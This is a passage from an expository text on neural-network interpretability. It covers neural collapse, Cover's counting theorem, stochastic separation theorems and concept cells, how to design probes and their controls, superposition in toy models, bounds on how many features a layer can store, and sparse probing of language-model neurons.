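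These results concern training photographs. Hui and colleagues compared training and test photographs for five image collections and several architectures. They divided the spread within classes by the spread between class averages, so a ratio of zero means complete collapse. On training photographs the ratio often came close to zero, though not for some networks on CIFAR-10 and two other collections. On test photographs it didn't become negligible in any setting they tried.

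A trained classifier should not be expected to collapse completely on new photographs, which would mean placing each one at the correct class's point. If it did this whatever the size of the training set, ten training photographs would be enough to produce the best possible classifier. More training data reduced the spread on test photographs, but never to zero.

These measurements remove the guarantee that a unit will separate a class on test photographs, but a unit can still do so when the class's activations haven't collapsed. The network's mistakes make this less likely. If a test photograph of a dog produces activations near the average for cats, the units for dogs will probably be low on it. One of Papyan and colleagues' networks mislabelled 11% of CIFAR-10's test photographs at the end of training.

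The guarantee is also weaker in earlier layers. In a preliminary experiment with a small network trained on 1,000 images of digits, Hui and colleagues found that the last hidden layer collapsed earliest and most, and the first hidden layer collapsed least. Even the last hidden layer of an ordinary network can be far from the orthogonal form. AlexNet's last hidden layer uses ReLUs, but Gale and colleagues found no separating unit among the 2,239 they tested there, so its class activations are almost certainly not both collapsed and orthogonal.

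Complete collapse makes separating units impossible for any category narrower than a training label. Hui and colleagues imagine grouping CIFAR-10's ten classes into two labels of five classes each, such as "animals" and "objects". If a network trained on the two labels collapses completely, every animal produces the same activations in the collapsed layer, so no unit or direction there can separate birds from frogs. A classifier that relies on that layer could assign at most 20% of images to the correct one of the original ten classes.

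### Defining the category by the unit

Letting the unit define the category guarantees that every unit separates something. Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin (2018), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of small neural ensembles in high-dimensional brain*, discuss a "neuron-centered" idea of concepts, in which a concept is whatever pattern in the input makes a group of cells respond selectively. Their example is a cell that fired to both Luke Skywalker and Yoda from *Star Wars*. It could be called a "Famous Jedi" cell, though not a Luke Skywalker cell. They observe that grandmother cells exist in this sense.

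Any unit trivially separates one category of inputs from the rest, namely those on which its activation is above some threshold. If a unit has a different activation on each of 100 photographs, it defines 99 such categories, one for each place to put the threshold. But this doesn't guarantee that the network has a unit for a category chosen in advance, such as monarch butterflies.

Gorban and colleagues distinguish neuron-centered concepts from the concepts people use to communicate, which they describe as compromises between different individuals' neuron-centered concepts. A neuron-centered concept can change quickly. They describe a cell that responded to a picture of a patient's relative but not to the Eiffel Tower. After the patient saw a single picture of the relative at the tower, the cell's response to the tower increased significantly, so its neuron-centered concept had grown to include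 the tower.

Looking at what a unit responds to is still a good way to find categories worth testing on new pictures. If "Famous Jedi" correctly describes the cell, the cell should also respond to Obi-Wan Kenobi but not to Darth Vader's stormtroopers.

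## Why some separating direction can almost always be found

In the two-unit layer from the dog example, neither unit separated the dogs from the rest, but subtracting one unit from the other did. In a layer with thousands of units, some such combination, or direction, will separate almost any short list of inputs from another, even if both lists are chosen at random. A separating direction is therefore weak evidence that a layer represents a category unless it also passes further tests.

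### The geometric condition

A layer of *d* units turns each input into a point with *d* coordinates, one per activation. The convex hull of a set of points consists of all their weighted averages, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. For three points, it is a filled triangle. If *X* and *Y* are finite, a direction separates them exactly when their convex hulls have no point in common.

A direction's score for a weighted average of points is the same weighted average of their scores. If every member of *X* scores at least *t* and every member of *Y* scores less, the same is true of every point in their hulls, so the hulls can't meet. If the hulls don't meet, the weights can be *p* − *q*, where *p* in the hull of *X* and *q* in the hull of *Y* are the closest pair of points. The boundary halfway between *p* and *q* then has one hull on each side. If part of the hull of *X* crossed it,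 moving from *p* towards that part would give a point in the hull closer to *q* than *p* is, which is impossible. The same argument applies to *Y*.

The two units in the dog example were *a* + *b* and *b*, where *a* is 1 for a dog and *b* is 1 for an outdoor scene. No direction separates the photographs that have a dog or an outdoor scene but not both. Those photographs are at (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the rest are at (2, 1) and (0, 0). Both pairs have the same midpoint, (1, 0.5), so their convex hulls meet.

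Linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities, takes polynomial time to find a separating direction or prove that none exists.

### Cover's counting theorem

In 1965, Thomas Cover worked out how many ways of dividing a set of points into two groups a direction can achieve. For *p* points in *d* dimensions, the number of separable labellings is

*S*(*p*, *d*) = 2 [C(*p* − 1, 0) + C(*p* − 1, 1) + … + C(*p* − 1, *d*)]

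where C(*n*, *k*) again counts the ways to choose *k* things from *n*, and is zero if *k* is larger than *n*. The points must be in general position. In a plane, this means that no three are on a line, and in *d* dimensions it means that no *d* + 1 are on one flat boundary.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds the points one at a time. Take a separable labelling of the first *p* points. If some separating boundary passes through the new point, tilting it slightly puts the point on either side, so the labelling extends in two ways. Otherwise it extends in only one. Forcing a boundary through a given point uses up one degree of freedom, so the number of labellings that extend in two ways is *S*(*p*, *d* − 1). Therefore

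*S*(*p* + 1, *d*) = *S*(*p*, *d*) + *S*(*p*, *d* − 1)

and the formula follows by repeating this step. (Orhan's version has no threshold. Adding a unit that always equals 1 turns the threshold into one more weight, which is why the sum here runs up to *d*.)

For four points in a plane, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. In the dog example, the two missing ones are the odd category above and its opposite.

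The separable share of all 2ᵖ labellings equals the chance of getting at most *d* heads in *p* − 1 coin tosses. If *p* is no more than *d* + 1, there aren't enough tosses to exceed *d* heads, so every labelling is separable. At *p* = 2(*d* + 1), there are 2*d* + 1 tosses, and the share is exactly one half. In a layer of 4,096 units, the change from almost all to almost none is abrupt:

| Inputs | Share of labellings that some direction separates |
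|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,097 | 100% |
| 8,000 | 98.5% |
| 8,194 | 50% |
| 8,500 | 0.05% |
| 9,000 | about 1 in 10¹⁷ |

If we labeled 1,000 photographs by tossing a coin, some direction in this layer would still separate the heads from the tails. By comparison, a million single units can pick out every subset of a set of inputs only if the set has at most 22 inputs.

The proof also shows that such a fit is of little use for predicting the label of the next photograph. If a separating boundary can pass through a new point, the labelled points don't determine its label. With 1,000 photographs in 4,096 dimensions, the next photograph's label is undetermined for every labelling, because some directions that fit all 1,000 put it in the category and others leave it out. Even with ten times as many inputs as adjustable weights, a random separable labelling leaves a new point's label undetermined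 about one time in nine.

Real activations may not be in general position. If the activations of 4,096 units vary in only 100 independent ways, *d* is effectively 100, and half of all labellings of 202 inputs cannot be separated. In such a layer, a direction that separates 10,000 photographs would almost never exist if their labels were random.

### One point against millions

Nearly all the labellings that Cover counted put about half the points in each group. A category with a single member is much easier to separate, as Gorban and Tyukin (2017), in *Stochastic Separation Theorems*, show. Suppose *M* points fall at random, uniformly, inside an *n*-dimensional ball of radius 1. To separate a point *x* from the others, they use *x* itself as the direction:

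score of *y* = (*x*₁*y*₁ + … + *x*ₙ*y*ₙ) / length of *x*

No fitting is necessary. For any threshold *r* between 0 and 1, the chance that this works for every one of the *M* points is at least

1 − *Mr*ⁿ − ½*M*(*M* − 1)(1 − *r*²)^(*n*/2)

Separation can fail in two ways. First, the point *x* may be too close to the centre to reach the threshold *r*. This has probability *r*ⁿ, because a ball of radius *r* has that share of the volume. Second, another point may score above *r* in the direction of *x*. That point must lie in a cap cut off one side of the ball. The cap fits inside half of a smaller ball of radius √(1 − *r*²), so this has probability at most ½(1 − *r*²)^(*n*/2). Adding these probabilities over all points and pairs gives the bound.

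With 100 dimensions and *r* = 1/√2, both powers equal 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵. Gorban and Tyukin give the example of 2.7 million points, where the probability that every point is separable from all the others is above 0.99. The bound puts the chance of even one failure at about 0.3%. This is consistent with Cover's theorem, under which half of all labellings of 202 points in 100 dimensions are not linearly separable, because the 2.7 million labellings that single out one point are a tiny fraction of the 2^2,700,000 possible ones.

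The effect is weak in low dimensions but grows very quickly as the dimension increases. In *High-Dimensional Brain in a High-Dimensional World*, Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin (2020) calculate how large a random set can be for all its points to be separable with 99% probability. They use points on the surface of a ball and a somewhat different threshold. The guarantee covers 2 points in 10 dimensions, 542 in 30, about 102,000 in 50 and 245 million in 80.

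### The argument for concept cells

Gorban and Tyukin think these theorems might explain cells like the one that fired in response to Jennifer Aniston. They assume that a cell adds up weighted inputs and fires when the sum exceeds a threshold, that it has many inputs, and that the inputs are statistically independent. They argue that extreme selectivity then follows from the geometry.

Tyukin, Gorban and colleagues (2017), in *High-dimensional brain*, simulated this with 1,000 random stimuli and 1,000 model neurons, each with its weights pointed at a different stimulus. Neurons with fewer than 6 inputs also responded to stimuli other than their own, but with about 20 inputs, practically every neuron responded only to its own stimulus.

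Calvo Tapia, Tyukin and Makarov (2021), in *Universal principles justify the existence of concept cells*, go further and conclude that concept cells are "not only possible but highly likely". Their model neurons start with random weights. If a neuron responds to each of *L* stimuli with probability *q*, the chance that it responds to exactly one is

*Lq*(1 − *q*)^(*L* − 1)

For large *L*, this is at most about 37%, however many inputs the neuron has. Learning then raises it, because whenever a neuron fires, its weights move towards the stimulus that made it fire, until they point along a single stimulus. In high dimensions, other random stimuli are nearly at right angles to that one, so the neuron stops responding to them. With 30 inputs per neuron, almost all the neurons became selective.

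A concept cell also has to respond to different versions of the same thing, and Calvo Tapia and colleagues use musical notes to show why this takes a second layer. The same note can reach the ear at different phases, and a sound wave half a cycle out of phase is the exact negative of the original, so the two average to silence. This is true of every note, so the convex hulls of any two notes both contain silence, and no direction in the raw sound can separate one note from another at all phases. In the model, first-layer neurons learn individual waves, and second-layer neurons learn to group waves that arrive close together in time. If the model's other settings stay the same, the number of inputs required grows with the cube of the number of stimuli in the group.

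### Where the argument falls short

The mathematics is sound, but it only shows that a separating neuron could be built or learned. Tyukin and colleagues write that "we can always construct a neuron" that detects a given stimulus. Singling out each of 2.7 million points in 100 dimensions takes 2.7 million directions, but a layer of 100 units can single out at most 100 of the points, one at the top of each unit's ranking.

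How likely concept cells are therefore depends on how the brain learns. The 37% limit in the model of Calvo Tapia and colleagues is evidence that high dimensionality isn't enough. Their learning rule makes each neuron specialise in whatever already excites it. Training an image classifier instead changes all the weights to reduce errors in the labels, and the theorems don't imply that this will make any unit selective for a single input or category.

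Averaging a category's activation vectors gives a direction that separates a small category better than a large one. Suppose a layer has 4,096 dimensions, and its activation vectors all have length 1 and are unrelated to one another. An unrelated input then typically scores about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, in any fixed direction. In a category of *m* unrelated inputs, each member scores about 1/√*m* in the direction of their average. Five members would score about 0.45, far above the other inputs. A thousand members would score only about 0.03, and around 2% of all other inputs would score higher than the average member. A fitted direction can do better than the average, but Cover's theorem limits how much better if there are many inputs.

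The guarantees are more conservative than this estimate. Tyukin and colleagues' guarantee that a neuron can separate two random stimuli from 1,000 others requires about 120 dimensions, and for five stimuli it requires more than 400. Fewer dimensions were enough in their simulations.

Members of a real category are related, which helps separate them from other inputs. Gorban and Tyukin (2018), in *Blessing of dimensionality*, show that if the members' vectors point in sufficiently similar directions, the guarantee of a separating direction need not weaken as the group grows. But whether images of bicycles produce similar activations depends on what the network has learned. The theorem assumes that similarity, so it can't explain why a trained network would have it.

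Tests on working systems show the same difference between small and large groups. Gorban and colleagues describe a pedestrian-detection network that sometimes reported pedestrians where there were none. They picked 25 of these false alarms at random and found one direction, in the activations of a 4,096-unit layer, that separated all 25 from correct detections without harming the detector's performance on its training images. When they tried to remove more false alarms with one direction, they gradually began to lose real pedestrians. In a test on a face detector, a single direction removed 90% of the false alarms but also 5% of the correct detections.

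The pedestrian result is useful for fixing 25 mistakes. It is also a good reason not to treat a separating direction as strong evidence of a concept, since nobody would say the layer had a concept of those 25 photographs.

The theorems assume that points are well spread out. *General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds* (Grechuk, Gorban and Tyukin, 2020) states that extreme values must be rare and that no small region may contain a large share of the probability. A collection with many near-identical photographs violates the second condition. Gorban and colleagues acknowledge that real data do not always meet these conditions.

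In theory, moderate departures from a uniform spread are tolerable, but the guarantee then covers smaller sets. One theorem by Grechuk and colleagues allows the points to be up to 3 trillion times as dense in some places as a uniform spread would be. In 100 dimensions, it guarantees that every point is separable in a set of about 900, compared with 2.7 million for the uniform ball. In 200 dimensions, the theorem's figure rises to 8 million.

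**Effective dimension.** The *n* in these formulas is the number of independent ways the data vary, which can be far smaller than the number of units. If the activations of a thousand units rise and fall together, the points lie on a line, and only the two at the ends can be separated from the rest. In the pedestrian test, one direction could correct the 25 errors perfectly when the researchers kept more than 87 principal components (the combinations of units that vary most), but not when they kept 50 or fewer.

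The same caution applies to brain cells. A cell in a rat's hippocampus can receive around 30,000 excitatory inputs, but Gorban and colleagues expect the number of functional connections to be several orders of magnitude lower. They argue that a few dozen would still be enough. Their figures support this, provided that the inputs vary independently and the cell only has to pick out single stimuli.

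### What makes a fitted direction informative

Some direction will fit almost any labels on a small set of inputs, so a linear probe has to be tested on held-out inputs, which are not used to fit it. If the labels come from coin tosses, a probe that fits 1,000 photographs perfectly will still average 50% on new ones. If a probe scores 95% on new photographs, the activations contain information that predicts the labels. That information could still be a shortcut, even if the data have not shifted in the ways described earlier.

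*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. The probe could learn that "walk" is usually a verb without using anything the network has computed about the sentence. This shortcut also works on new sentences because common words recur.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They give every word a random label and keep it wherever the word appears, so "walk" might be a noun in every sentence. Since the labels have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and memorising its label. They then compute

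selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

which is unrelated to the TabPFN score of the same name. If a probe scored 97% on the real task and 92% on the control, its selectivity would be only 5 points, and memorised words could account for much of the 97%.

The same idea would work for a bicycle probe fitted to frames from a few hundred videos. We could give all frames from a video the same randomly chosen label, and fit the probe to some frames from each video. If the probe then predicts the labels of the remaining frames, it can recognise individual videos, and its accuracy on bicycles may partly depend on doing so.

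A more powerful probe can memorise more. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes had higher selectivity than small neural networks at similar accuracy on the grammar task. A simpler reason to restrict probes is that a powerful one can do a computation that the layer hasn't done. A neural network fitted to the two-unit layer from the dog example could easily pick out photographs with a dog or an outdoor scene but not both, although no direction in that layer separates them.

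*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. This measure penalises a probe that needs a long description or many examples to reach its accuracy, so researchers don't have to tune the probe's size to make it selective.

Another check is to fit the same probe to a network with random weights, where it can do surprisingly well. Gorban and Tyukin recount in their 2018 paper that Frank Rosenblatt showed that a large enough layer of random units makes any set of distinct inputs linearly separable. A separating direction can therefore exist before training, so the probe is evidence that training helped only if it does better on the trained network than on the untrained one.

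A probe's accuracy may not show how much training improved a representation. Hewitt and Liang compared the second layer of ELMo, an early language model, with random representations. Grammar probes were about equally accurate on both, but their selectivity was much higher on ELMo.

**Disputes over control tasks.** Hewitt and Liang intended control tasks to measure what a probe can learn by itself. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested this by running a control task on both a trained model and a random one. Accuracy was substantially lower on the random model, so control accuracy also depends on the network. A network that makes individual words easy to recognise will raise control accuracy and lower selectivity, even if it also represents grammar well.

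*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike natural language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. This criticism is fair if the two tasks are meant to be equally difficult, but matters less if the aim is to measure how much memorising words could achieve.

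*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the network genuinely encodes the property. This conclusion seems too strong, because a control task tests only for the shortcut it imitates. A grammar probe might rely on word endings or on a word's place in the sentence, and a control task that assigns random labels to whole words is a poor test for either.

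*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) designed its controls around the most likely shortcut. It used probes to predict which of a language model's internal states lead to success on a task. Success rates differ between positions in the text, so a probe could score well just by detecting the position. One control gives every state at a position the same random label, which shows how much a probe can gain by recognising positions. A stricter one shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which leaves each position's success rate unchanged. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the stricter control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in the other, which is more than position alone can explain.

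*Refit the Probe* (2026) used a similar control on simpler tasks, such as tracking whether a running count is odd or even. It swapped whole sequences of labels between inputs, which again preserved what position alone could predict. On the odd-or-even task, the control probes averaged between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes scored at least 99.97%. The real probes were clearly reading something specific to each input, but this doesn't show whether the network used it.

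## Why training gives some units one category and others many

A layer has infinitely many directions but only a few thousand units. A direction that separates one category from the rest would therefore line up with a single unit only by coincidence, unless something in the network or its training makes that alignment more likely. In most layers, the network applies a function such as ReLU to each unit separately, which does make it more likely.

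### What makes single units special

Suppose two units in a layer without such a function have activations of 3 and 1, and the next layer computes twice the first plus the second, giving 7. If the two units are replaced with their sum, 4, and their difference, 2, the next layer can still get 7 by computing 1.5 times the sum plus 0.5 times the difference. These weights work for every photograph, so the network's output never changes. The same is true of any rotation of the layer, because the next layer's weights can undo it. The output therefore gives no reason to prefer the original units to their mixtures.

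With a ReLU, the replacement fails. Suppose the two totals before the ReLU are 3 and −5, so the activations are 3 and 0. The sum and difference of the totals are −2 and 8, which the ReLU turns into 0 and 8. Half the sum and half the difference of those are 4 and −4, so the next layer can't recover 3 and 0 in the same way.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) say in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a layer like this has a privileged basis, meaning that its axes differ from other directions. Most language models are transformers. A transformer's neurons have a privileged basis, but its residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to, does not. A privileged basis makes it sensible to ask what a single unit responds to, but doesn't guarantee that the unit responds to only one category.

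In 2017, *Network Dissection* tested whether single units in a trained network are more interpretable than random combinations of them. Earlier work had found no difference. The test used the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. It counted how many different concepts matched at least one channel, then rotated the layer at random and counted again. The rotated layer matched 80% fewer concepts. The number of matches fell as the rotation grew.

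The rotation destroyed no information, since an added step could reverse it before the next layer. So training had aligned some concepts with individual channels, although the network could have classified scenes equally well without this alignment. The result provides little evidence about whether single units separate categories, because the standard for matching a concept was low. But it is good evidence that searching single units is better than searching random directions.

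### Holding several things at once

One reason networks develop dedicated units is that they have to represent several things at the same time. In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations*, Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2014) studied small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry their activations forward. When they trained a network to recall a series of words, many hidden units completely separated one letter or word from all the others. Networks trained on one letter or word at a time did not develop such units. These are separating units in the strict sense, which Gale and colleagues later failed to find in AlexNet.

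Bowers and colleagues' explanation is that overlapping patterns become ambiguous when a network adds them together. Suppose a layer of four units represents four names:

| Name | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monica | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Joey | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ross | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rachel | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each pattern is easy to recognise by itself, but Monica and Joey together produce (1, 1, 1, 1), and so do Ross and Rachel. This layer's activations therefore can't show which pair is present, a problem called the superposition catastrophe. If each name had its own unit, the two pairs would activate different units. In the University of Bristol's announcement of the work, Bowers suggests that the cortex may learn selective codes for the same reason, to support short-term memory.

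Some shared codes fail for this reason, but a network can avoid ambiguity without dedicated units. Each unit is active in two of the patterns (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), yet every pair of patterns has a different sum. The ambiguity returns if a unit's activation can't exceed 1, because every pair then produces (1, 1, 1). The advantage of dedicated units for the task therefore depends on the kind of unit and on how many things can be present at once.

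Network size is a rival explanation, since words have to share units in a smaller network but can each have their own when there are many more hidden units than words. Spare units may be necessary for the effect, but two examples from the 2016 follow-up, *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information in a selective manner?*, suggest that they aren't enough. A unit that separates the letter "j" is number 113 in its network. A non-selective unit from a network trained on one word at a time is number 160, so that network also seems to have had far more units than there are letters.

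### Storing more features than units

Elhage and colleagues studied the opposite pressure, towards sharing units. By a feature they mean roughly a property of the input, such as fur or a curved edge. A network could use far more features than it has units, and most features are absent from most inputs. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has units by giving the features overlapping directions. Bowers's similarly named superposition catastrophe is what can go wrong when several stored items are active at once.

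Their toy model compresses *n* features into a smaller number *m* of hidden values, then tries to recover them:

*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Here *x* is the list of features, *h* the hidden values, *x*′ the reconstruction and *b* a list of constants. Each feature is zero on most inputs and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Column *W*ᵢ of the matrix *W* is the direction of feature *i* in the hidden layer. Training reduces the squared error, weighting each feature's error by its importance *I*ᵢ.

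Without the ReLU, the loss behaves like the sum of two terms:

Σᵢ *I*ᵢ(1 − |*W*ᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ *I*ⱼ(*W*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ)²

The first term falls as the network represents more features. The second term, interference, grows when feature directions overlap, because an active feature then changes the reconstruction of others. In a linear network, storing more than *m* features never lowers the total loss, so training keeps the *m* most important features and drops the rest.

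The ReLU changes this. If only feature *i* is active, at full strength, its interference with feature *j* becomes

*I*ⱼ ReLU(*W*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ)²

and a negative overlap costs nothing, because the ReLU turns it into zero. A negative constant *b*ⱼ can remove small positive overlaps as well.

The smallest example has two equally important features and one hidden value. The network can keep the first feature and always output the average for the second, or it can store both in opposite directions, as *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂. It then treats a positive *h* as the first feature and a negative *h* as the second. If *x*₁ is 0.8 and *x*₂ is 0, this gives 0.8 and 0, which is correct. If *x*₁ is 0.8 and *x*₂ is 0.6, it gives 0.2 and 0, so each value is off by 0.6.

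If each feature is active on a share *p* of inputs, independently of the other, the average loss is *p*/3 − *p*²/4 for keeping one feature and *p*²/3 for sharing:

| Share of inputs with each feature | Loss if one feature is kept | Loss if both share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 80% | 0.107 | 0.213 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 1% | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

Sharing has the lower loss when *p* is below 4/7, or about 57%, because a dropped feature causes errors whenever it is active, while sharing causes errors only when both features are active, which happens with probability *p*². At *p* = 10%, sharing has the lower loss even if the second feature is only about 6% as important as the first. Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this size and found that the networks switched abruptly between the arrangements as the features became rarer or their relative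 importance changed.

### When the toy network shares its units

The hidden layer in that model has no ReLU, so its axes aren't special. Elhage and colleagues therefore added one, and trained networks with five hidden units on ten features of decreasing importance. At each level of rarity, they trained 1,000 networks and examined the one with the lowest loss:

| Share of inputs with each feature | Units dedicated to one feature | Remaining units |
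|---|---|---|
| About 50% or more | 5 | none |
| About 20% to 50% | 3 | two units encode three features |
| 15% | 2 | three units encode five features |
| 12% | 1 | four units encode six features |
| 5% to 8% | 0 | five units encode eight features |
| 4% or less | 0 | each feature activates two of the five units |

In the first row, the other five features are missing. As features become rarer, the network stores more of them and more of its units become polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. In the row for 20% to 50%, only the three most important features keep their own units.

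In the last row, all ten features fit because five units can form exactly ten pairs. Each unit belongs to four pairs, so it can't separate any one feature from the rest.

This is the same kind of code as the four names above, with the same weakness. One feature on units 1 and 2 plus another on units 3 and 4 can produce the same pattern as one on units 1 and 3 plus another on units 2 and 4. But this confusion requires at least two active features. If each of ten features is active on 4% of inputs, only about 6% of inputs have two or more active, compared with 99% if each is active on half of inputs. The two lines of work are therefore consistent, since overlapping codes add much more error when a network is trained on several words at once than when it is trained on rare features.

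How often features occur together matters as well as how rare each one is. In Elhage and colleagues' experiments, features that always appeared together ended up at right angles where there was room, while features that never appeared together ended up in opposite directions. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, express this as a product:

effective interference = overlap × share of inputs with both features × average product of their strengths

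Two features with an overlap of 0.5 interfere very little if they are active together on only one input in 10,000. At equal strengths, a pair with an overlap of 0.05 that is active together on half of all inputs interferes 500 times as much. Costa and Tolooshams applied the measure to sparse autoencoders, so it describes learned features rather than how networks train, but the toy model follows the same logic.

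This may be part of the reason AlexNet has no separating units for its labels. Each photograph has only one label, so the network rarely needs to represent a monarch butterfly and a goldfinch at once. Elhage and colleagues note that many units in the early layers of InceptionV1, another image network, clearly detect one thing, such as a curve at a particular angle, whereas such units seem rare in large language models. This difference also fits the toy results, because curves are common and useful in photographs, while most facts and phrases a language model needs are rare. But these networks differ in many other ways, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far the toy results generalise.

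The five-unit model is also flawed because its task doesn't need the hidden ReLU. If the hidden layer has adjustable constants, training raises them until every unit stays positive and behaves linearly. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained networks to compute absolute values, which does require a ReLU. With three features and six units, each feature got two units of its own, one for positive values and one for negative.

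A layer can have polysemantic units even when it has enough units to give each feature its own. The earlier two-unit layer stored only two features, yet one of its units responded to both dogs and outdoor scenes. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three ways this can happen without superposition, including when features are at right angles to one another but don't line up with the units. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work showing that noise, or a training penalty that favours sparse activations, can also produce polysemantic units by accident.

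### How many features a layer can store

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, calculated how far sharing can go if a direction must be able to read each feature. They assume that each feature has a fixed vector, and that a layer's activations are the sum of the vectors of the active features, each multiplied by the feature's value. At most *k* of the *m* features are active at once, and every such combination must be readable to within a fixed error. The number of units *d* that this takes is, up to constant factors,

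at least (*k*² / log *k*) log(*m*/*k*) and at most *k*² log *m*

If we could use any computation to read the features, about *k* log(*m*/*k*) units would be enough. Reading them with directions therefore takes roughly *k* times as many units.

The upper bound comes from choosing the vectors at random. Give each feature a vector whose entries are all +1/√*d* or −1/√*d*, and use the same vector to read it. If every overlap between two vectors is below 1/(2*k*), then *k* active features together change the reading of another feature by less than one half. A threshold of one half then correctly detects every yes-or-no feature. Following the constants in the proof, such vectors exist once *d* exceeds 16*k*² ln *m*:

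| Features stored | Active at once | Units that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | 22,000 |
| 1 million | 20 | 88,000 |
| 1 trillion | 10 | 44,000 |

Doubling the number of active features quadruples the number of units, while a million times as many stored features only doubles it.

To prove the lower bound, Garg and colleagues show that if a layer has too few units, any large group of features must contain a pair that interferes by more than 1/*k* of the permitted error. There are then so many such pairs that at least one feature is affected by 2*k* others. At least *k* of those shift its reading in the same direction, and if they are all active, the error exceeds the limit. The same bound holds for yes-or-no features read by applying a threshold along a direction, provided that *k* is less than √*m*. It also holds if the readout includes a constant and a ReLU.

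These results are about directions, and single units can separate far fewer features. If each feature sometimes occurs alone, a unit can separate at most one. So in the first row of the table, at most 22,000 of the million features, or about 2%, could have a separating unit. The random layout probably has none, because each unit responds positively to about half of the features.

The theorem proves that an efficient layout exists, but not that training will find it. The lower bound also assumes that the network must handle every combination of *k* features correctly, so a network that can tolerate errors on rare combinations may need fewer units.

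### Training for more dedicated units

If sharing units between features lowers the loss, forcing units to specialise should raise it. In the two-feature example, with each feature active on 10% of inputs, reserving the hidden value for one feature makes the loss about nine times as high. A layer with more units could avoid this increase.

Changing the training objective can reduce sharing. The contrastive loss that Kini and colleagues studied favours separate units for labelled classes. Elhage and colleagues tried adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs altered to cause mistakes. Superposition had made their toy networks more than three times as vulnerable to these alterations, because altering one feature also disturbs the features that overlap with it. Adversarial training reduced superposition, but eliminated it only when the alterations were 80% as large as the input.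 Elhage and colleagues also expect robust networks to perform worse, because without superposition they represent fewer features.

Another approach is to limit the connections between units. A unit with only a few non-zero incoming weights can't combine many features from the layer below. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI used this idea in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) to train language models in which most weights are zero. They then looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of a set of simple tasks. The circuits were about 16 times smaller, on average, than those in dense models with a similar pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. Removing only a circuit's units severely damaged the sparse model's performance on the task. Sparser weights also led to sparser activations in the residual stream.

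The two models had a similar loss, so the smaller circuits don't simply reflect a weaker model. A model with most of its weights at zero has far fewer adjustable numbers than a dense model of the same width, so it presumably has to be wider to predict text equally well. Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps that translate between their activations. This could help people study a dense model without replacing it.

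A small circuit is only indirect evidence of dedicated units, because a unit with three incoming connections may still respond to three unrelated things. The 16-fold figure doesn't measure how well any unit separates a category. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the claim of interpretability from circuits to single weights. It cites a 2026 post whose title raises the possibility that weight-sparse circuits are "interpretable yet unfaithful", meaning they are easy to understand but may be a poor account of what the full model does.

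## Neurons, small groups of neurons and learned features compared

To detect French text from a language model's activations, one can read a single neuron, combine a few neurons, or train a second model to re-express a layer's activations as learned features and read one of those. Researchers began training second models because many neurons respond to several unrelated things, an effect of superposition. In the tests so far, single neurons have done surprisingly well on broad categories, such as a language or a topic, while learned features have done better on narrow ones, such as a particular two-word phrase. A direction fitted to labelled examples of the category usually does better than a single neuron or a learned feature.

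### Sparse probing

A sparse probe is a linear probe that can use only *k* neurons. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, used sparse probes to look for more than 100 categories in seven language models from the Pythia family, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. The categories included languages, programming languages, parts of speech and people's occupations. For each category and layer, the method is as follows:

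1. Run the model on labelled text and record the activation of every neuron in the layer.
2. Choose *k* neurons that look promising.
3. Fit a linear probe to those neurons alone.
4. Score the probe on text that was not used to fit it, then repeat with a smaller *k*, down to one.

The second step is the hard one because there are about 4 × 10²⁹ ways to choose 10 neurons from 4,096, and finding the best choice is NP-hard. A common shortcut is to rank neurons by the difference between their average activations on inputs inside and outside the category. Gurnee and colleagues also fitted a probe to many neurons, kept those with the largest weights, and repeated this until only *k* were left. For small *k*, they used a slower method that finds a provably optimal set among neurons that pass a first filter.

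They scored the probes with F1, which is high only if precision and recall are both high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

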